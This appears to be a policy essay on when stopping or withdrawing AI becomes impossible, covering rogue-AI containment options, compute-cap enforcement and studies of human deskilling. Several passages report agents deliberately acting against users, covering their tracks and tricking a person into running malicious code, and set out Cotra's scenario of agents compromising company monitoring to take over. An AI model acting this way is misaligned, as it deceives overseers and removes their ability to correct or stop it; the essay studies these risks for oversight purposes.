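Another option is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. One way is to disrupt the system that directs data between networks. That would require control of nearly all the large "backbone" operators at once, and most are probably outside the United States. Another is to shut down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate these servers and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this approach may be more manageable.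 But many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

People could also disconnect the internet physically. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some could still take other routes, including satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

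The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other, more specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. The vermin would have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. The hunter would have to be capable enough to win and still obey people, which Vermeer suspects may be incompatible requirements. One advantage for the hunter is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers this approach relatively more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

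The paper concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective way to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes preventing such a crisis all the more important. It also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because a country acting alone at short notice would run great risks and probably not achieve enough. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a separate RAND crisis exercise in which many participants also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue agent had spread that far.

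Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, and non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI. The paper also excludes attacks on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. Yet a real response would probably rely on many governments taking local measures at once, which Vermeer says prior planning could make possible. The paper is therefore strong evidence that the United States could not improvise a good plan alone, but much weaker evidence about what a group of states could do if they had agreed beforehand which sites each would cut power to.

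In 2025 there was little sign of such preparation. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating risks and that there was no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommended that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider compulsory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. A year later OpenAI named poor escalation of early warnings as one cause of the Hugging Face incident. It is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

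### What AI agents can do, and what they tend to do

Vermeer's rogue AI is much more capable than any system in the 2026 disclosures. METR's term "rogue deployment" fits present systems better. It means a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected that within months agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust.

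The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without any public announcement. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. Both facts would tend to make the published picture look better than the full one. They have less bearing on whether METR judged the agents' limits correctly.

Some agents break rules to finish their tasks. METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Some of the agents tried to cover their tracks. Britain's AI Security Institute also caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). In one case, an agent tried to trick a person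 into running malicious code.

There is much less evidence of a lasting drive to escape human control. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were trying to get a better score, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. But an agent can be hard to stop even if it does not value its own survival. If its task is impossible and it rarely gives up, staying online and keeping its access both help it keep trying. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

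In August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew the more alarming conclusion that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting deployment running inside an AI company (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Cotra thinks such agents could plausibly go on to take over. They could compromise the company's monitoring and recruit the newer, more capable models it was building. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents could come to control the company and the development of its future systems.

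Cotra's forecast is about the hidden deployment, not a takeover within six months. Cotra also assumes that agents which cheated together on a test would go on to pursue longer plans against the company. Cotra concedes that the July agents made little effort to be stealthy, but thinks they could easily have been stealthy if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is plausible for hiding a cheat during one week. It is harder for agents to stay hidden from a company that is looking for them, through model changes and repeated security checks, and nobody has yet seen agents do this.

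### Who keeps the machines running?

Sceptics answer that AI cannot keep running without people. It runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity from power stations that people operate. When machines break down, somebody has to replace them. On this view, even an AI with a million copies still depends on technicians and electricity companies, and people could defeat it by cutting off its supplies and waiting. The July incidents fit this argument, because OpenAI still controlled the machines running its agents and could end its own test runs.

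Vermeer assumes from the start that the rogue AI might be able to "survive and function without human maintainers". The sceptics doubt this, so the paper does not refute them. Without that ability, an AI could outlast an emergency shutdown and still fail within months or years as its hardware wore out.

The sceptics would be wrong in the most literal sense only if machines took over the physical work. Robots that could repair a data centre would keep an AI running for longer, but to last indefinitely it would also need to produce electricity, chips and more robots. Cutting off supplies could fail even before machines could do all this, because the same power stations and networks serve hospitals and water systems, and people might have to restore them before the last copy of the AI had stopped.

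In Cotra's scenario, people keep the AI agents running, so the agents don't need robots. The agents have compromised the systems that would have warned the technicians and the company. The company could cut the power at any time, but it does not know that it should, so it keeps buying chips and the technicians keep replacing parts.

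## When could a halt to AI development no longer be enforced?

Governments can enforce a halt on training more capable models as long as that training requires something inspectors can find, currently a very large number of chips. They might be able to enforce it even if they could never find every copy of a model that is already running.

### Why inspectors could enforce a halt today

The usual unit for counting AI chips is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. In a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to train a model with 10^22 operations and two years to train one with 10^24. A training run of 10^26 operations would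 take them 200 years. Finishing that run in 100 days would require nearly 12,000 H100s, along with the building, cooling and electricity to support them.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100 chips by its size and power use. They are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100.

Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory, because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China is still developing its own supply chain. Most of the finished chips are in two countries. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in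 *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

A halt would let people go on using existing models, so inspectors would have to find the chips and also tell whether they were being used for training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the work that a data centre had declared.

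### How better algorithms wear away a fixed cap

All of this depends on training remaining expensive, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the improvement at about sixfold a year. If some ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, then after t years it will take

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

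| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Suppose the law bans any training run above 10^25 operations. The ban rules out this ability today, but after about 15 months a developer could train it legally, although nobody has changed the law or broken it. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a cap of L operations keeps out an ability that now needs C operations for

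t = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(g)

For an ability that needs 10^26 operations today, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 22.7 years |

Each tenfold cut in the cap makes it last about 15 months longer at the sixfold rate. Slowing the research can add much more time. If a ban on algorithm research cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold (a figure chosen only for illustration), a cap of 10^24 would last more than 11 years instead of less than three. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They use an older estimate of threefold a year, and warn that progress can also come in jumps. The transformer,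 the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another such jump could shorten the time a cap lasts by more than a year.

The table probably overstates how fast a cap would fail during a real halt. Researchers achieved the sixfold rate while their supply of chips for experiments was growing, and a halt would take many of those chips away. The table also doesn't show which abilities are dangerous, and nobody knows how much compute those abilities would take.

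New figures from Anthropic suggest that the legal thresholds are already too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had long assumed much higher figures, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The strongest models may be exceptions that used more.

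AI safety laws in California and New York both apply at a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10^25 since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident unregulated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese account, reports Kaplan's view that a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data. So a limit on a company's total research compute could still work where a limit on each run fails.

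Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting agreement in place.

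### More chips, and models that nobody can recall

The number of chips to keep track of is growing quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

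The danger from a growing stock of chips comes from the ones that inspectors miss. A larger stock is no harder to inspect if it sits in the same few data centres. But suppose inspectors always miss 1% of the chips. When the whole stock grows 2.6-fold, so does the hidden part, and if algorithms become six times as efficient in the same year, the hidden chips can do nearly 16 times (2.6 × 6) as much useful training as before. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

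But governments could reverse this trend by having inspectors track every new chip. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the hidden stock would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies that other people have already made. From the day of release, neither the developer nor any government can withdraw the model. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users.

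By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models but forbid improving one with more than 10^23 further operations, which still takes enough chips that inspectors would have some chance of noticing. A halt therefore can't reduce the AI abilities available to people below those of the models whose weights are already public.

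The problem is worse if a released model can do AI research. People could then use it to find more efficient algorithms, and inspectors would have to monitor what people did with existing models as well as what they trained. Scher and colleagues expect that monitoring to be much harder, which is one reason they want a halt before such models exist. In August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to speed up this research substantially. By December 2026, McCandlish was warning that AI had begun to take on more algorithm research, and that progress could accelerate even without larger training runs.

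### What the main proposals assume about the time left

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later plans differ in what they would limit and in their estimates of how long the limits would hold.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes preventing the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. He would still allow powerful AI tools that lack this combination. His plan would set hard caps on the compute used to train AI and to run it, first through national law and later through international agreements. The chips themselves would eventually enforce the caps, much as a phone's security features block unapproved software.

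Aguirre assumed that there was little time, citing forecasters who in early 2025 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. The chips may not be ready soon enough. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and older chips would then need to be replaced or refitted. Until that was done, Aguirre's caps would depend on laws and inspectors.

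MIRI's draft is stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The coalition would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The aim is to prevent, for decades if necessary, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task.

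Scher and colleagues believed their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025, but warned that delay could weaken it. Their cap of 10^24 operations was then slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. If efficiency has improved sixfold in the year since, a run at the cap now achieves what took 6 × 10^24 operations then, which is more than developers used for those models.

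In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival that tries to gain dominance through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks to bombing its data centres. Fear of sabotage, rather than a treaty, would then deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

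This scheme has no treaty deadline, but it works only if rivals can find and damage each other's AI projects. They can do both to a large data centre, but perhaps neither to a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building. Falling compute requirements would therefore weaken the threat of sabotage, just as they weaken a legal cap. The scheme is also aimed at bids for dominance, so two powers that advanced at the same pace could go on developing AI indefinitely without triggering it.

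*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, proposes "Plan A", which would let AI development continue under inspection, delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. If the agreement collapsed, the parties could destroy one another's compute. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes about ten years before it becomes practical to use compute that nobody can track.

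Kaplan's disclosure led some readers to question that assumption. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argues that publishing algorithms is safe only while every cluster able to exploit them is under inspection, and fears that this period may be nearly over. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, in which case a model of that level would still need about 10^26 operations.

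### Secret projects, defection and Chinese models

The most obvious way to defeat a halt is to train in secret. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price, that sum would buy about 96,000 H100s. Connected in a single cluster, those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers, and a site that large would be hard to hide. Even so, large numbers of chips can escape controls that stop well short of tracking every one.

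Supporters of Plan A reply that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones (Rodriguez and Cox summarise the argument). This is a good answer for Plan A, under which the open projects keep advancing, but a much weaker one for MIRI's halt. During a halt, a secret project would not have to keep up with anyone and could take longer. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on monitoring researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them, track where they work and protect whistleblowers.

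A country could also leave the agreement openly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends the plan, rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if other countries took days to detect a violation and destroy the data centres involved, the violator might already have copied its model weights and research elsewhere.

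How quickly a defector could succeed depends on which chips and factories the agreement lets countries keep. MIRI's draft keeps existing chips in use, and Scher and colleagues admit that this might leave others little time to react. If countries scrapped their chips and factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the services that run on those chips. As a compromise, the draft lets the coalition limit how many new chips it makes each year.

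Opponents of an American halt usually point to Chinese open-weight models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Chinese developers often publish their weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China. American companies would have less worth stealing, and Chinese companies would have weaker American models to use for "distillation", which means training a model on another model's outputs.

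That reply supports a temporary American slowdown, but not an indefinite one, since Chinese companies also do their own research. An agreement to stop further releases would have to include China. China's small share of the world's compute gives other countries some leverage over new models, but none over weights that people have already downloaded.

### What would be impossible, and what would need harsher enforcement

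No government can recall published model weights or make researchers forget a published method, so publishing either is irreversible in practice. Neither kind of publication makes a halt impossible by itself, because a government can still forbid anyone to build on what is already public.

Most of the other changes make a halt harder to enforce. While training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 operations, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres. If that number falls sixfold each year, then after three years they would have to look for clusters of sixteen chips running for most of a year, which a university or medium-sized company could own. After five years, a single H100 could do the training in about five months, so inspections would have to cover anyone who owns one.

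Under the definition by plans, the point of no return for a halt depends heavily on what burdens a government will accept to enforce it. A government willing only to inspect large data centres could reach that point within a few years, while one also willing to register individual chips and restrict research would have longer.

Ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough to continue AI development despite a halt. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try. A government that refused to monitor them could still close the factories that make specialised AI chips and shut down the data centres that use them. That would keep those chips from making the problem worse, but people would lose the AI they already use.

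## When would giving up AI cost more than a society would bear?

A halt on training leaves people with the AI they already use. If that AI proves dangerous, a society may have to give it up too, and the longer people have relied on it, the more they will lose. At both the economic point of no return and Alfour's soft point, they would lose more than they are willing to accept.

### How the cost builds up

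An insurance company might start using AI to settle claims. For the first few months, its 200 claims handlers would check every decision, and the old software would still run alongside the new. If the company gave up the AI at that stage, it would lose little more than the fee. After two years, it might have scrapped the old software, and 120 of the handlers might have retired or found other jobs. Going back would then mean buying a new system, then hiring and training 120 people while claims piled up. After five years, the company might be selling policies whose prices change every hour and promising to pay most claims the same day, which it could not do with human staff at any reasonable price. To give up the AI, it would have to stop selling these policies and rewrite its contracts with the garages and hospitals whose own AI systems deal directly with its system.

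Each of these steps is sensible. Few companies keep paying for software they don't use or staff with nothing to do. But the old software and spare staff made it cheap to go back, so the company loses that option as a side effect of saving money.

A single company can go back to working without AI more cheaply than a whole country can, because it can hire experienced claims handlers from its competitors or pay another insurer to take on some of the work. If every insurer gave up AI in the same month, they would all be trying to hire the same few people. If a government asked each company what withdrawal would cost and added up the answers, the total would therefore be too low.

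Investment raises the cost further. Banks lend money to build data centres, and pension funds buy shares in AI companies at prices that depend on profits many years ahead. Giving up AI would make pensioners poorer, and they could vote against it. This matters even though an economist would count only the lost services, since the money already spent on data centres is gone whether or not anyone uses them. If the losses made banks fail, companies that had never used AI could also lose access to credit.

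How much a society would lose also depends on what it goes back to. Replacing a dangerous model with an older, safer one might take a few weeks and make some services worse. Giving up AI altogether would mean finding people to do all the work AI had been doing. A society that keeps older models usable would therefore lose less by retreating, provided that the danger comes only from the newer ones.

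### Weighing the cost against the danger

Suppose a society gives up AI whenever

p × L > W

where p is the chance of a disaster that people believe they face if they carry on, L is the loss the disaster would cause, and W is the cost of withdrawal. Measure both L and W as a percentage of one year's economic output. If L is 200% and people put p at 5%, they will accept a withdrawal cost of up to 10%.

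Now suppose that withdrawal would cost 2% today and that the cost doubles every two years. After t years it is 2% × 2^(t ÷ 2), and it passes the limit at

t = 2 × log₂(p × L ÷ 2%)

where log₂ gives the number of doublings. These figures are invented, but they show how the date depends on what people believe:

| Believed chance of disaster | Highest cost people accept | Years until withdrawal costs more |
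|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 20% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 11.3 |
| 100% | 200% | 13.3 |

In year 6, withdrawal costs 16%. A society that puts the chance of disaster at 5% stopped being willing to pay for withdrawal more than a year earlier. If people raise their estimate to 20% after a serious accident, their limit rises to 40%, and withdrawal is acceptable again until about year 8.6. A society can therefore pass its limit without reaching an economic point of no return. But each doubling of the believed chance adds only two years, so the evidence of danger has to keep getting stronger to keep the option open. After 13.3 years, withdrawal would cost as much as the disaster, so even certainty that the disaster was coming would not justify it.

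Slowing the growth in the cost of giving up AI can gain more time than changing people's minds about the risk. If the cost doubled every four years instead of every two, a society that put the chance of disaster at 5% could still act until year 9.3. That is slightly later than if it had raised its estimate to 20% while the cost kept doubling every two years. A government could slow the growth by requiring important services to keep a working alternative to AI, but people would have to start paying for the alternatives while most still thought a disaster unlikely.

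The rule assumes that withdrawal removes the danger completely. If other countries kept using AI, one country's withdrawal might remove only half the danger. At a 5% belief, the limit would then fall to 5% of output, and the cost would exceed that limit after 2.6 years.

The rule becomes much harder to apply once withdrawal would kill people. If AI directs ambulances, manages the supply of medicines and balances the electricity grid, a sudden shutdown could cause many deaths, and Kaczynski's comparison of switching off with suicide would be close to literally true. If withdrawal would kill 1% of the population and the disaster would kill everyone, withdrawal still saves lives on average whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. But at a 5% chance, the disaster would probably never happen, and few governments would accept certain deaths now to prevent it.

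A society in that position could still give up AI slowly. It could keep using AI in hospitals and power networks while it rebuilt the alternatives, and stop using it elsewhere. Equipment is fairly easy to replace if there are factories to make it, but skilled workers are harder to replace because somebody has to remember how to do the work or be able to learn it again.

### What happens to skills that people stop using

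Students who rely on AI may never learn a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions that covered about 15% of the course, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group used only their notes and textbook.

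During practice, students using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. After the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, because many had used it as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm.

These students had missed a chance to learn a skill, not lost one they once had. The experiment did not test whether they could catch up with a few weeks of ordinary teaching. But it shows how a profession could run short of skilled newcomers even if its older members forgot nothing. The result for GPT Tutor also suggests that people could prepare for giving up AI by first using it to teach the work.

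The best-known evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The doctors who perform it, called endoscopists, look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

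Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to help from AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which may partly reflect a return to their usual level. The number of advanced adenomas found per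 examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' skills.

The Polish centres never gave up the AI during the study, so the results could not show whether the doctors would recover. A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of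 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after losing AI were 0.93 times their odds before they had it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure for adenomas in Budzyń and colleagues' Polish study was 0.69. The two studies measured different things, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors.

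Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Their trial can't confirm this, because they did not test the doctors without AI during the middle phase. The doctors may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any. The trial also covers only months of use, which is very different from a career spent with AI.

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Their hand-eye skills, such as reading instruments and steering, were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with all the automation off.

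They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. When they navigated with older radio equipment, only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing. In another test, 15 of the 16 pilots followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off.

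Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They also did not retrain and retest the pilots. But they cite a 1971 experiment in which people learned to fly, stopped for four months and were then retested. Again, hand-eye skills lasted well while cognitive skills deteriorated. This matters for giving up AI because today's AI mostly takes over cognitive work. Pilots whose minds wandered less did better in the NASA tests, so people who closely follow what a machine is doing may keep more of their skill.

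### A model in which skill collapses

These studies cover weeks or months of AI use, or test people only once. To estimate what happens over longer periods, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of skill and delegation. It has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full mastery. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. The left-hand sides are the rates at which H and D change.

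In the equation for skill, people learn by practising and forget by delegating. Learning depends on the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and is faster if they already have some skill. The rates of learning and forgetting are set by α and β. A small constant, ε, normally 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning, though slowly.

In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. Social pressure also leads them to copy the population's average delegation, D̄, and δ is the strength of that pressure.

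Under Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), people with a skill of 0.8 who delegate a tenth of their tasks to an AI with a capability of 0.9 gain about 0.007 of skill per step through practice and lose about 0.002 through disuse. Their skill is still rising, but delegation is growing by about 9% of its current level per step. If they delegated half their tasks at the same skill, they would gain 0.004 per step and lose 0.012. Losses start to exceed gains when they delegate about a quarter of their tasks. Someone who checked early would see rising skill and might conclude that the AI was doing no harm.

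The model has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing because they are better than the AI. This state is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything, and this state is stable at any level of AI capability. Which state a society ends up in depends on its initial skill and delegation, and at the boundary between the two outcomes, a slight difference in either one decides the result.

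Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, adding random variation and occasional AI failures. Everyone started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each level of AI capability:

| AI capability (K) | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

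Average skill falls most steeply at an AI capability of about 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. Raising capability from 0.85 to 0.90 removes nearly three-quarters of the remaining skill.

Compulsory practice helps people keep their skills, but less than the headline figure suggests. With AI capability at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more skill than they would otherwise have, which raises the average from 0.16 to only 0.31. To keep the average above 0.5, they have to do 40% of tasks without AI. Park and colleagues write in their introduction that modest requirements preserve most human capability, but their own figures don't support this.

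Practice also reduces output. They estimate that people would be about 20% less productive on AI-free days, so one such day in a five-day week would cost about 4% of output. In the earlier illustration, that is twice what withdrawal would cost at the start, and it would recur every year. A government could reduce the cost considerably by requiring practice only in jobs that must continue during a shutdown, such as running hospitals and water supplies.

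A common reply is that people who hand over one task have more time to become good at others. Park and colleagues tested this in a version with two skills. Average skill rose slightly when AI could do only one of them well and people put all their spare time into the other, but people lost both skills when AI was good at both. Even that slight rise would be little help if AI were withdrawn, since a doctor who had left the scans to AI and become better at talking to patients still couldn't read them.

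### How much of the model to believe

Park and colleagues say that existing evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its structural predictions, and that people should treat the 0.85 threshold as a hypothesis. The number comes from the simulation with random variation. Without that variation, the equations keep the high-skill state stable until AI capability reaches 1. The threshold should also depend on the starting point, because a population that began with more skill or less delegation would be further from the boundary.

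Even the decay rates are on weaker ground than they allow. They calculate each rate from a single measured decline with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time

The estimate for students uses the 17% gap between those who had GPT Base and those who never had AI, which measures missed learning rather than forgetting. The estimate for pilots uses a 38% decline over 240 months. That figure seems to come from a test in which six of 16 pilots flew the wrong heading, but there were no earlier scores to compare against. Only one of the 16 had difficulty finding the radio station, and applying the same formula to that task would give a rate about seven times lower.

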